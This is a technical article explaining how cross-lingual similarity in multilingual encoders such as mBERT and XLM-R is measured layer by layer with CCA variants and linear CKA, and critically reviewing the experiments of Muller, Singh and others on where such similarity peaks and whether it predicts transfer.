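# Layer-by-layer similarity between languages in multilingual language models, measured with CKA

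## How similarity between languages is measured layer by layer

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages. To see how it handles the same content in different languages, researchers feed it sentences and their translations and record the vectors it computes at each layer. They then calculate one score per layer for how similar the two sets of vectors are. These scores, plotted against layer number, form the layer profile of a language pair. In the best-known experiments, similarity rises towards the middle layers and falls near the output.

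This research grew out of trying to explain why several multilingual models can learn a task from English examples alone and then do it in Russian or Hindi, although their training never paired a sentence with its translation. The models may contain language-neutral features, which are directions or units that carry the same content and that the model uses in the same way whatever the input language. A high similarity score in the middle layers seems to be evidence for such features, but the strength of that evidence depends on the index used, because common indexes define similarity differently.

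### Two multilingual encoders

Most of the best-known measurements come from two models, multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R. Both are multilingual encoders, which are transformers (the standard architecture for language models) that learn by filling in missing words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced this training method for English. The method splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks 15% of them at random. It replaces 80% of those with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model must then predict the original token at each chosen position from the words on both sides.

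Google's mBERT applies this recipe to the Wikipedias of 104 languages. It has 12 layers with 768 units each, 179 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 120,000 tokens (Wu and Dredze, 2019, *Beto, Bentz, Becas*). Nothing in its training links a word, sentence or document to its counterpart in another language. The input also has no marker showing which language it is in (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019, *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*). The languages share the network and the vocabulary, so a string such as "DNA" starts from the same vector in an English sentence and in a Chinese one.

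Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues at Facebook introduced XLM-R, the larger successor, in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). It covers 100 languages and was trained on more than two terabytes of filtered web text, again without translations. The Base version has 12 layers of 768 units, like mBERT. It has more parameters than mBERT, 270 million, mainly because its vocabulary has 250,000 tokens, each of which needs a vector. The Large version has 24 layers of 1,024 units and 550 million parameters.

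Inside either model, a sentence is a list of vectors, one per token. In mBERT, each vector starts as the sum of three vectors, which represent the token, its position and the input segment it belongs to. Each layer then updates the vector in two steps. Attention adds a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the sentence, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately and adds its output. A layer's output vectors are its hidden states. If the starting vectors count as layer 0, a 12-layer model has thirteen points at which to compare two languages. The model predicts a masked token from the last hidden state at that position, and the token normally belongs to one particular language. This is one reason to expect the top layers to differ from the middle ones.

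Both models are good at zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, in which a model is fine-tuned on a task in one language and tested in another. Pires and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script. The model then labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, although none of its labelled training data was in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Transfer is uneven, though, and accuracy from English to Japanese was 49%. On XNLI, a test in 15 languages of whether one sentence follows from another, XLM-R averaged 80.9% after fine-tuning on English, 14.6 points above mBERT.

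### From parallel sentences to one score per layer

The measurement uses parallel sentences, which are translations of one another, listed in the same order for each language. The model processes each sentence separately. Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, follow what has become the usual procedure. At each layer, they drop the special tokens that mark the start and end of the input and average the hidden states of the remaining tokens to get a vector for the sentence.

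This averaging, or mean pooling, is used because a sentence and its translation seldom have the same number of tokens or the same word order, so there is no natural way to match them token by token. Averaging also removes the differences between words within a sentence. A layer profile from mean-pooled vectors therefore measures similarity between sentences, and two languages could score high on it even if their individual words line up poorly.

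The alternative is [CLS] pooling, which uses only the vector of a special token placed at the start of the input. BERT is trained to use this vector to predict whether two passages were consecutive in the source text. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before the model is fine-tuned. The choice of pooling explains much of the disagreement between published layer profiles of mBERT.

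Once every sentence has a vector, the vectors for one language, such as English, form a matrix X with one row per sentence and one column per unit. The vectors for a second language, such as French, form a matrix Y of the same shape, in which each row represents the translation of the sentence in the same row of X. A similarity index turns the two matrices into one number, and repeating this at each layer gives the layer profile. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, did this for models with eight layers, starting at layer 0, which gave nine scores for each pair of languages. Studies typically use thousands of sentences. For example, Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, used 10,000 per language pair.

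Only the order of the rows links each sentence to its translation, so shuffling the rows of one matrix breaks the pairing and leaves everything else about the two languages unchanged. The score after shuffling is the shuffled baseline, and the difference between the matched score and this baseline is the part that depends on translation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses this procedure, reporting a score at every layer, including layer 0, with a shuffled control alongside the matched sentences. Many earlier profiles report only the matched score.

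### Canonical correlation and its two repairs

The older family of indexes goes back to canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from 1936. Each column of X records how one unit responds to all the sentences in turn. CCA looks for a weighted sum of the English columns and a weighted sum of the French columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the sentence pairs, and the correlation it reaches is ρ₁. It then looks for a second pair of weighted sums, each uncorrelated with the first one on its own side, and obtains ρ₂. With 768 units per language this can go on 768 times. The plain CCA index is the average of the results:

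CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Some researchers average the squares ρ² instead, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, lists both versions as standard.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced canonical correlation analysis to the comparison of neural networks in *SVCCA*, where they describe a layer as a subspace. With m sentences, each unit is a vector of m numbers, and the layer is the space that those vectors span. Two layers are alike if they span similar spaces, regardless of which units span them. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) derive the correlations by first rescaling each layer's activations so that the sentences vary equally in all directions, then taking the singular values of the covariance between the two layers. After the rescaling, a direction along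 which the English sentences differ enormously counts no more than one along which they hardly differ.

That is a drawback if the low-variance directions are mostly noise, and Raghu and colleagues found evidence that many are. In an image classifier with a 512-unit layer, 25 well-chosen directions gave almost the same accuracy as the full layer. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) therefore finds the principal components of each matrix and keeps only the leading ones that together account for 99% of the variance. It then averages the canonical correlations between the two sets of components it kept.

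Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed a year later, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. If hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum on the English side, scaled to unit length, and xⱼ is the column of the j-th English unit, then

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩| and PWCCA(X, Y) = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

PWCCA gives a direction a large weight when it accounts for much of the units' activity. Morcos and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data with a known amount of shared structure. As they added noise dimensions, the plain average fell well below the true value, SVCCA did better, and PWCCA stayed closest. But PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the two languages being compared, so English against French can give a different score from French against English.

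### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced the index behind most of the well-known layer profiles, centered kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear version, which is the one that cross-lingual studies generally use, it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each column of X and Y has already had its mean subtracted, the raised T swaps rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Up to a constant factor, YᵀX contains the covariance between every French unit and every English unit. The numerator adds up the squares of these entries, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1.

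The same number has a second reading, and it is the more intuitive one. The matrix XXᵀ has a row and a column for each sentence, and each entry is the dot product of two English sentence vectors, which measures how alike the two sentences are at that layer. YYᵀ does this for the French translations. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up gives exactly the numerator above:

‖YᵀX‖² = Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ

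Linear CKA is then the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as two long vectors, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it. It compares English with English and French with French, and asks whether the two patterns of resemblance agree. At no point does it measure the distance from an English sentence to its French translation. (Other versions of CKA swap the dot product for another measure of resemblance. Kornblith and colleagues found that the commonest alternative, a Gaussian function of distance, gave similar results in most of their experiments.)

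A third form shows how CKA relates to CCA. Let u₁, u₂, … be the principal components of the English sentences, each a unit-length list with one number per sentence, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues, which are proportional to the variance that each component carries. Let v and μ play the same parts for French. Then

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Removing λ and μ and dividing by the number of components gives mean-squared CCA. Linear CKA is therefore roughly CCA with each pair of directions weighted in proportion to the variance in both sets of representations. It applies this weighting symmetrically, unlike PWCCA, and needs no cut-off, unlike SVCCA. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) gives the lack of a cut-off as a reason for its popularity.

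The indexes differ most clearly in which changes to the vectors they ignore. An index is invariant to a change if making that change to one language's vectors never alters the score. The table follows Kornblith and colleagues, with an added column for shifts. Every index here is invariant to shifts because each begins by subtracting the mean.

| Index | Shift | Uniform scaling | Rotation | Any invertible linear map |
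|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | only if the cut-off keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | yes | yes | no | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |

(Rotation includes reflection and any reordering of the units. PWCCA fails the test because its weights add up absolute values unit by unit, and a rotation mixes the units.)

Kornblith and colleagues argue for the combination in the last row. Two networks that start from different random weights need not represent the same feature in the same unit, so an index that compares them should be invariant to rotations. They argue that invariance to every invertible linear map goes too far, because the scale of a direction affects training, and the large principal components of independently trained networks tend to agree, which suggests that scale carries information. An index with this full invariance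 also returns the same value for any set of vectors once a layer has at least as many units as there are sentences. CKA has a small-sample bias too, but a milder one.

Their experiments support the argument more strongly for image networks than for transformers. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts and asked how often the most similar layer in another copy was the corresponding one. Linear CKA found it 99.3% of the time, PWCCA 11.1%, plain CCA 1.4% and mean-squared CCA 10.6%. On transformers, which are the relevant case for language, CKA had no consistent advantage. In a test on ten translation encoders of 12 sublayers each, with vectors taken at the end of a sublayer, linear CKA scored 73.6%, PWCCA 87.0% and mean-squared CCA 95.2%. With vectors taken at another point within the sublayer, linear CKA scored higher than all three CCA measures. It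 is hard to conclude from these figures that CKA is a better index than CCA for mBERT.

### Four sentences in two dimensions

An example with four English sentences and a two-unit layer illustrates the invariances. The sentences' vectors are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the corners of a square. Their mean is zero, so centring does not change them.

In the first case, French is English shifted by (10, 0), so the translations lie at (11, 1), (11, −1), (9, 1) and (9, −1). Subtracting the French mean turns Y back into X, so linear CKA and the other three indexes are all exactly 1. Cosine similarity compares each sentence directly with its translation, and is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It is 0.77 for the first two pairs and −0.62 for the last two, for an average of about 0.07. Sentence matching, which checks whether the nearest French neighbour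 of an English sentence is its translation, succeeds for two of the four sentences.

The vector (10, 0) is the language offset, the difference between the two languages' average vectors at a layer. Real models also have such an offset. Pires and colleagues took 5,000 English sentences with their German translations, computed the average offset from English to German at each layer of mBERT, and added it to each English sentence's vector. The nearest German sentence was then the correct translation more than half the time at all but the bottom layers. They concluded that the two languages are "separated in space" but share a common subspace. CKA subtracts the offset before measuring similarity.

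Rotation doesn't change the score either. A quarter turn of the French square moves (1, 1) to (−1, 1) and puts every French vector at right angles to its English counterpart. The translation of the first sentence then lies exactly where the third English sentence is, but linear CKA is still 1.

Stretching is another matter. Let French multiply the first coordinate by ten and leave the second alone, which gives (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). CCA rescales both axes to equal variance, so it stays at 1. For CKA, XᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 400 and 4, YᵀX has 40 and 4, and all other entries are zero:

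CKA = (40² + 4²) / (√(4² + 4²) · √(400² + 4²)) = 1616 / (5.66 × 400.02) ≈ 0.71

The score drops because stretching changes the dot products between sentences, which the pairwise form of CKA compares. In English, the first sentence has a dot product of 0 with both the second and the third, so it is equally close to both. In French, the two products are 99 and −99. The square has become two tight pairs far apart, so the pattern of similarity among the sentences really has changed. Further stretching barely lowers the score, which levels off at 1/√2, or about 0.707. If the English sentences were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, the corresponding floor would be 1/√768, or about 0.04, which is why a few dominant dimensions can determine a real model's CKA score.

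In the last two rows of the next table, English has one long axis and one short one, with its sentences at (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). In the first of these rows, French agrees with English along the long axis and has unrelated values on the short one. In the second, French agrees with English only on the short axis.

| French compared with English | Mean cosine of translation pairs | CCA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
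|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by (10, 0) | 0.07 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by a quarter turn | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First axis stretched tenfold | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Agrees on the long axis only | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Agrees on the short axis only | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

CCA scores 0.50 in both of the last two cases, which is the fault Kornblith and colleagues find with it. CKA has the opposite tendency and scores 1.00 (0.9999 before rounding) even though half of the dimensions have nothing in common. SVCCA reaches its extreme values more crudely, by discarding the short axis before computing any correlations, because the long axis alone carries 99.01% of the variance, just over the usual cut-off. Its score of 1 in the stretched case therefore depends on a single French direction. PWCCA stays at 1 under the quarter turn only because both correlations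 there equal 1, so their weighted average is 1 whatever the weights.

Which of these changes should lower a similarity score depends on the score's purpose, and CKA can be a poor guide to zero-shot transfer. A classifier trained on the four English sentences at the corners of the square might learn to answer yes when the first coordinate is positive. It would classify all the stretched French vectors correctly, although CKA is 0.71. It would answer yes to all four shifted vectors and be right on only half of them, although CKA is 1. It would also be right on half after the quarter turn. A real fine-tuned model is less rigid because its layers also adapt to the task, but its final step still applies the same fixed function to the hidden states of every language.

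Del and Fishel argue that invariance to rotation makes sense for comparing separate networks but not for comparing languages within one multilingual model. Unit 5 is the same unit whichever language comes in, and the layers above apply the same weights to it, so there is no need to work out which units correspond. They propose correlating each unit with itself across the two languages instead. A CKA near 1 means that a layer arranges the sentences of two languages in the same pattern, but it doesn't show whether the two patterns have the same location or orientation. Checking that requires comparing the vectors directly, for example by measuring the language offset or matching sentences.

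## Multilingual BERT: similarity rises to layer 5 and then falls

Muller and colleagues used linear CKA to measure the similarity between languages at each layer of mBERT, then reset parts of the model to see which layers zero-shot transfer depends on. The results of the two experiments agree for the lower half of the model. The upper half is harder to interpret because similarity between languages falls there, yet transfer depends little on what those layers learned in pretraining.

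### The profile for English and Russian

The parallel sentences come from PUD, a collection of 1,000 sentences in many languages with a grammatical analysis of each. (That is a small sample for vectors of 768 units, which can inflate CKA.) Muller and colleagues mean-pooled the token vectors at every layer and compared English with each other language. They did this for the pretrained model and again after fine-tuning it on three tasks:

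- Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on.
- Dependency parsing links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. The score is the percentage of words with both the right link and the right label for it.
- Named-entity recognition (NER) marks the names of people, places and organisations. Its score, F1, combines the share of names that the model finds with the share of its marks that are correct.

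Between English and Russian, CKA climbs steadily to layer 5, where it reaches 78.1% in the models fine-tuned for parsing and tagging and 78.2% in the one fine-tuned for NER. From there it declines. The pretrained model has the same rise and fall, so the pattern doesn't come from fine-tuning. The appendix adds French, German, Turkish, Indonesian and Arabic, and all five follow the same trend, although three of them are unrelated to English. (Singh and colleagues had found no such alignment in 2019, using [CLS] vectors.)

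Muller and colleagues give no shuffled baseline, so the 78% can't be read as the share of content that the two languages have in common. The change in similarity across layers is more informative than its absolute value.

### Resetting layers before fine-tuning

A similarity score can't show whether the model uses the similarity, so Muller and colleagues designed a second experiment. They replaced the weights of two neighbouring layers in the pretrained model with random numbers, then fine-tuned the whole model on a task in one language. They tested it in that language and in the others, and compared the scores with those of a model that had kept all its pretrained weights. Each score is an average over five runs.

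Fine-tuning retrains the reset layers, but only on examples in the source language. If fine-tuning on English restores the English score but leaves the other languages well below their old scores, the lost weights must have held something that the other languages needed and that English examples couldn't supply.

The table gives the results with English as the source. The first row shows the scores without any reset, and the other rows show the change in points. "Others" is the average over the remaining languages in a set of 17.

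| Layers reset | Parsing, English | Parsing, others | Tagging, English | Tagging, others | NER, English | NER, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.98 | 53.23 | 96.51 | 79.37 | 83.30 | 64.17 |
| 1–2 | −0.96 | −15.77 | −0.30 | −8.94 | −2.66 | −8.28 |
| 3–4 | −0.66 | −6.51 | −0.25 | −2.49 | −2.14 | −5.09 |
| 5–6 | −0.93 | −3.39 | −0.40 | −1.66 | −1.43 | −3.07 |
| 7–8 | −0.55 | −1.47 | 0.00 | −0.88 | −0.63 | −0.79 |
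| 9–10 | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.05 | +0.20 | −0.23 | −0.47 |
| 11–12 | −0.09 | +1.00 | +0.02 | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

Resetting layers 1 and 2 to random weights before fine-tuning lowers an English parser's score by less than a point in English and by almost 16 points in other languages. The drop in other languages is smaller for each higher pair of layers. Resetting layers 11 and 12 lowers the English score by 0.09 points and raises the score in other languages by 1.00. Models fine-tuned on Russian or Arabic behave similarly. For example, resetting layers 1 and 2 lowers an Arabic NER model's score by 2.37 points in Arabic and 16.10 points in other languages.

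Resetting the top two layers improves parsing slightly in all sixteen other languages, from 0.18 points for Slovenian to 1.82 for German. The gain doesn't extend to tagging, where Arabic loses 2.74 points.

Resetting more layers increases the contrast. When layers 1 to 4 start out random, English parsing falls from 88.59 to 83.10 and French from 68.94 to 37.29. When all twelve layers start out random, the model still scores 74.58 on English, but only 3.70 on French and 2.95 on Russian. This architecture can therefore learn a good deal of English parsing from the task data alone, but almost all of its transfer to other languages comes from pretraining.

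The averages combine very different results for individual languages. When Muller and colleagues reset layers 1 and 2 of the English parser, every language in Latin script lost more points than any language in another script. The Latin-script losses range from 10.57 points for Indonesian to 31.84 for Czech, and the others from 4.05 for Arabic to 9.13 for Hindi. (The sixteen losses average 17.5 points, slightly more than the published 15.77, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The split may arise because the first layers use word pieces that a language shares with English. But some of the non-Latin languages could not lose many points because their parsing scores were already low, such as 11.99 for Japanese. In NER there is no such split, and the largest losses are in Chinese and Hindi.

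Transfer to another language might also be worse just because the test text is unlike the training text. To check this, Muller and colleagues fine-tuned on an English collection of legal, news and Wikipedia text, then tested on other kinds of English text. Resetting the first two layers lowered the parser's score by 0.91 points on literature, 2.14 on web text and 1.97 on noisy tweets. The drop was 7.86 points on a French collection. It was 5.82 points on French translations of the original English test sentences, which have the same subject matter, although that set has only 110 sentences.

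With this control for subject matter, only layers 1 and 2 are clearly more important for other languages than for English, and they are well below the layer where CKA peaks. Resetting layers 3 and 4 lowered scores by 2.69 points on the French translations and 2.42 on English web text. Resetting layers 5 and 6 lowered them by 2.42 and 2.54 points, respectively.

Finally, Muller and colleagues combined the two experiments by resetting four layers at a time, fine-tuning for NER in English and measuring CKA with Russian again. Resetting layers 1 to 4 lowered similarity and reduced the Russian F1 score from 58.3 to 34.7. Resetting layers 5 to 8 gave 52.0, and resetting layers 9 to 12 gave 59.1, slightly better than no reset. Resetting the lower layers also reduced CKA in the other languages and tasks they plotted.

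They describe the damaged model as having "no alignment", but a fall in CKA without a baseline can't show that. One would expect the joint drop if transfer depends on similarity, but also if the reset had simply left the model unable to process Russian, which would lower both numbers whether or not one depends on the other.

### How "language-agnostic" layers can differ between languages

Muller and colleagues conclude that mBERT has two parts, a multilingual encoder in the lower layers and a "task-specific, language-agnostic" predictor in the upper layers. But CKA between languages falls in the upper layers, which should mean that these layers treat languages less alike.

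Part of the conflict comes from what the reset test measures. The test erases the pretrained weights of layers 11 and 12 before fine-tuning, so it can't show whether those weights processed different languages similarly. The reset layers then learn only from English examples. If they also work on Russian, the Russian vectors from layer 10 must already resemble the English ones in the ways that matter for the task. The test is therefore good evidence about the output of layer 10. It also shows that transfer doesn't require the original top layers, so "not needed for transfer" would describe them better than "language-agnostic".

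CKA also falls in fine-tuned models that kept their top layers, and those models transfer well too. A tagger that chooses among 17 parts of speech with a linear final step uses at most 16 directions of a 768-unit vector. The remaining 752 can differ between Russian and English without changing any labels, but these differences lower CKA if those directions carry much of the variance. The tagger also works on individual words, whereas this CKA compares averages over whole sentences. A low CKA in the upper layers is therefore compatible with the languages sharing the few directions that the task uses, although Muller and colleagues did not look for such directions.

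### Why similarity might rise and then fall

The usual explanation for the rise is that the lowest layers are still close to individual tokens, which differ between languages. Pires and colleagues offer this as an intuition in a footnote on why sentence matching works poorly in mBERT's lowest layers, and they expect the effect to be strongest for languages that share few word pieces. As attention mixes in context, the vectors depend less on spelling and more on what the sentence is about.

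An experiment on pretraining gives this some support. In *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020) trained BERT models from scratch on 15 languages and tested how well the vector of an English word picked out its translation. With a million sentences per language, cutting the training inputs to 20 tokens made the matches much worse, even though the total amount of text stayed the same. The models evidently use long stretches of context to bring languages together, though the experiment doesn't show at which layer.

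The standard explanation for the fall is that mBERT has to fill a gap in a French sentence with a French word, so the vectors near the output must carry language-specific information. Pires and colleagues offer this as "one possible explanation" for the drop in sentence matching in the last few layers. *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) gives the same reason for a similar drop in word matching, where mBERT's very last layers do worse than layers 8 to 10.

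There is good evidence that the top of the model contains and uses language-specific information. In *It's not Greek to mBERT*, Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) sorted word vectors from many languages into clusters and scored how well the clusters matched the languages. The score was 35.5% for mBERT's token embeddings, the vectors it starts from, and 80.5% for its last layer. They then trained a series of linear classifiers to recognise a vector's language, and removed every direction the classifiers used from both the last layer and the output vectors. The share of English words among the model's ten best predictions for English tokens fell from 78% to 41%. Many of the new predictions were translations of the original word, and the predictions' average similarity in meaning to it hardly changed (0.47 before, 0.44 after).

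Liu and colleagues changed the output language more directly. They calculated the language offset between two languages at one layer, added a multiple of it to the vectors of an English sentence, and let the remaining layers run. Adding the English-to-Chinese offset at layer 10 turned 48% of the output tokens into Chinese, excluding tokens that both languages use. Doubling the offset raised this to 90%, and tripling it to 99.5%. The output was a poor translation, but many tokens were correct word for word. Layer 10 or 11 gave the best word overlap with a reference translation in seven of twelve language directions. They take this as a sign that the last few layers hold more language-specific information. A late change could also work better because fewer layers remain to undo it.

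Wu and Dredze trained a simple classifier to identify the language of a text from mBERT's averaged vectors, and it was right about 96% of the time at every layer they tested. Language information is therefore present throughout the model, not just near the output. This result still fits this account if language explains a small part of the differences between vectors near the input and a large part near the output, because a trained classifier can pick up a weak signal, whereas clusters reflect the strongest one. However, Gonen and colleagues compared only the two ends of the model, so their results don't show whether language's share starts to grow at layer 5.

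A more serious gap in the explanation is that linear CKA ignores the language offset, while most of the evidence above concerns roughly that kind of information. For CKA to fall, French sentences must also be arranged differently relative to one another than their English translations are. Word prediction could cause this, because the final vectors have to single out particular tokens, and languages differ in how they divide meanings among words and in how the tokenizer splits those words. Two sentences that need similar tokens in English may need quite different ones in French.

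Sentence matching is better evidence on this point. Pires and colleagues correct for the offset before they look for the nearest neighbour, and matching still gets worse in the last few layers, so something other than the offset must be changing there.

*Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models* (Chung, Févry and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct test of whether word prediction makes the top layers language-specific. mBERT uses the same table of token vectors at the input and at the output, where it scores candidate words. Chung and colleagues trained multilingual models of the same depth and width with two separate tables, using output vectors of 128, 768 or 3,072 numbers. If word prediction is the cause, a larger output table should do some of the language-specific processing and leave the layers below more alike across languages.

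That is largely what happened. With the smallest output vectors, English–German sentence matching dropped sharply after layer 8. With larger vectors, matching was more accurate and declined more gently between layers 7 and 11. The last layer still did worse than the one before it in every model, so larger vectors delayed the drop but did not remove it.

Transfer changed in the same direction. On XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, removing the last layer improved results for the models with output vectors of size 128 and 768, but removing any layer from the model with size 3,072 made results worse. This also helps explain why Muller and colleagues found parsing gains after resetting layers 11 and 12, since in an ordinary mBERT those layers may hold much information that is needed only for word prediction.

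The test has two weaknesses. A larger output table also made the models better at filling in words, raising accuracy from 59.0% to 62.3%, so part of the improvement in matching may come from a better model overall. Chung and colleagues also measured sentence matching, not CKA, and the two start to fall at different layers. CKA falls after layer 5, while sentence matching doesn't fall until about layer 8 and word matching peaks between layers 8 and 10. Word prediction is a convincing explanation for the last few layers, but there is much weaker evidence that it explains the decline in CKA between layers 5 and 8, where translations are still easy to match.

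### Whether similarity predicts transfer

If similarity between languages supports transfer, an English model should transfer best to the languages most similar to English inside mBERT. To test this, Muller and colleagues ranked languages by their CKA with English, averaged over all layers, and by their "cross-lang gap", the score in the source language minus the score in the target language. They compared the two rankings using Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

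| Task | Fine-tuned models | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Tagging | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| NER | 0.47 | 0.43 |

(The appendix gives 0.74 for tagging in the fine-tuned models.)

These correlations are positive, which contradicts Muller and colleagues' conclusion that better alignment leads to better transfer. They define the gap so that a large value means poor transfer, so a positive correlation between CKA and the gap would mean that languages similar to English transfer worse. Their layer-by-layer plots also show the correlations on a scale from 0 to 1, so the sign is not a misprint in a single table.

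Most likely, they calculated the gap the other way round or reported the size of each correlation without its sign. Either way, the correlation is equally strong. With English as the source, the English score is the same in every gap, so ranking languages by gap exactly reverses their ranking by score. If the sign is a mistake, the correlation between CKA and parsing scores in the target language is 0.76. The reset experiment also supports this reading, since similarity and transfer fell together there, but nothing in the published text confirms it.

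The NER result is weak under either reading. With 17 data points, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Both 0.47 and 0.43 fall short, although Muller and colleagues call all the correlations significant. It is also unclear why there are 17 data points, since the 17 languages include English, which leaves only 16 others. If the extra point is English compared with itself, it automatically ranks first on both measures, and removing it would lower 0.47 to about 0.36 and 0.76 to about 0.71. NER may also correlate less well because its scores, unlike those for parsing and tagging, don't come from the PUD sentences that Muller and colleagues used for CKA.

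Even the stronger correlations don't show what causes what. Grammatical resemblance to English might lead to both similar vectors and good transfer. Pires and colleagues found that tagging transfers better between languages that share more word-order features. Models fine-tuned on languages with subject–verb–object order, like English, averaged 81.6% on other languages of that type and 66.5% on those that put the verb last.

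The amount of training text is another possible common cause. When Liu and colleagues raised it from 200,000 to a million sentences per language, their BERT models got much better at matching words across languages and at transfer on XNLI. They changed the amount for all 15 languages together, but differences between languages could have the same effect, since some have far more Wikipedia text than others. Muller and colleagues adjusted for neither factor, which would have been hard to do convincingly with 17 languages.

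In the pretrained model, their layer-by-layer correlations are strongest at layer 6 for all three tasks, close to the peak in CKA. The plots in the appendix number the layers from 0, so this may be the seventh layer. In the fine-tuned models, the layer with the strongest correlation varies, most of all for NER.

Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared CKA with measures of linguistic similarity in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, a study of in-context learning, in which a model reads a few worked examples in its prompt and its weights stay fixed. They gave six small language models, of up to 4 billion parameters, four examples in one language and a question in another, for seven tasks and up to 18 languages. The four linguistic measures cover syntax, ancestry, sound systems and features in general, and few combinations of task and model showed even a moderate correlation between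 these measures and performance. CKA between mean-pooled vectors from the last layer correlated with performance much more strongly, though the strength varied by task and model.

This makes it less likely that CKA predicts transfer only because it reflects language distance, at least for in-context learning. The amount of training text could still explain the link, because the models did best when the question was in English or another language with plenty of text, and two such languages may also have similar vectors. Philippy and colleagues don't report separating how well a model knows the target language from how much the examples help.

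Their results also show a limit on what CKA can predict. The languages in which the models answered questions best were among the least useful for the examples, with a correlation of −0.93 between the two roles. Thai examples helped with English questions more than English examples helped with Thai ones. CKA can't account for that difference because it gives each pair of languages a single score, regardless of order.

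## The contrary result on [CLS] vectors and its re-analysis

Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) compared languages layer by layer in mBERT before Muller and colleagues did, and found nearly the opposite. In *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, they reported that translations are most alike near the input and become less alike with depth. They concluded that mBERT has no interlingua, or representation of meaning that is the same for every language. Later work traced the disagreement to their use of [CLS] vectors and PWCCA. Similarity falls with depth only when the two are combined.

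### The experiment and its precursor

Singh and colleagues used the uncased version of mBERT, which ignores capital letters and covers 102 languages. Their text came from XNLI, where each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis that may or may not follow from it. The model received both sentences at once, with the [CLS] token in front and a separator between them. Uncased mBERT was not trained on Thai, so they used the other 14 of XNLI's 15 languages. They added 14 more, including Czech, Finnish, Kazakh and Uzbek, by translating the first 15,000 examples with Google Translate. At each of the 12 layers, they put each language's [CLS] vectors into a matrix of 15,000 rows and 768 columns, then compared these matrices with PWCCA.

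Between English and each of five other languages, PWCCA is highest in the layers nearest the input, falls steadily, and jumps at the last layer. Singh and colleagues considered whether the choice of text might explain this pattern. Pretraining teaches the model to use [CLS] to predict whether the second passage followed the first in the source, but many XNLI hypotheses would never follow their premises in ordinary text. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on XNLI and measured again, but similarity still fell in the deeper layers.

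They attribute the jump at the last layer to a shared classifier with only three classes. That would fit a model fine-tuned on XNLI, which has three possible answers, but the jump also appears in the pretrained model, which has no three-way classifier. A similar explanation could still work, because pretraining uses the final [CLS] vector to decide whether two passages belong together. The vector may therefore vary mainly along one direction that serves this two-way decision in every language, and PWCCA gives such a direction a large weight.

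Singh and colleagues argue that a model with an interlingua should discard differences between languages as it processes a sentence, so similarity should rise with depth. They conclude that features which separate the languages dominate the [CLS] vector, and speculate that these features concern syntax and grammar. They also describe mBERT as partitioning its space among the languages. PWCCA can't support that description because it subtracts each language's average vector before the comparison, so the score could be the same whether English and German occupy the same region or two distant ones. A lower PWCCA means that the English and German vectors vary in less closely related ways from one example to the next.

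The question came from research on machine translation. In *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) had applied SVCCA to a single network of 375 million parameters that translated between English and 102 other languages. The network was trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs, and a token at the start of each input specified the output language. They ran it on nearly 3,000 sentences, each available in every language, averaged the hidden states over each sentence, and kept the directions that accounted for 99% of the variance.

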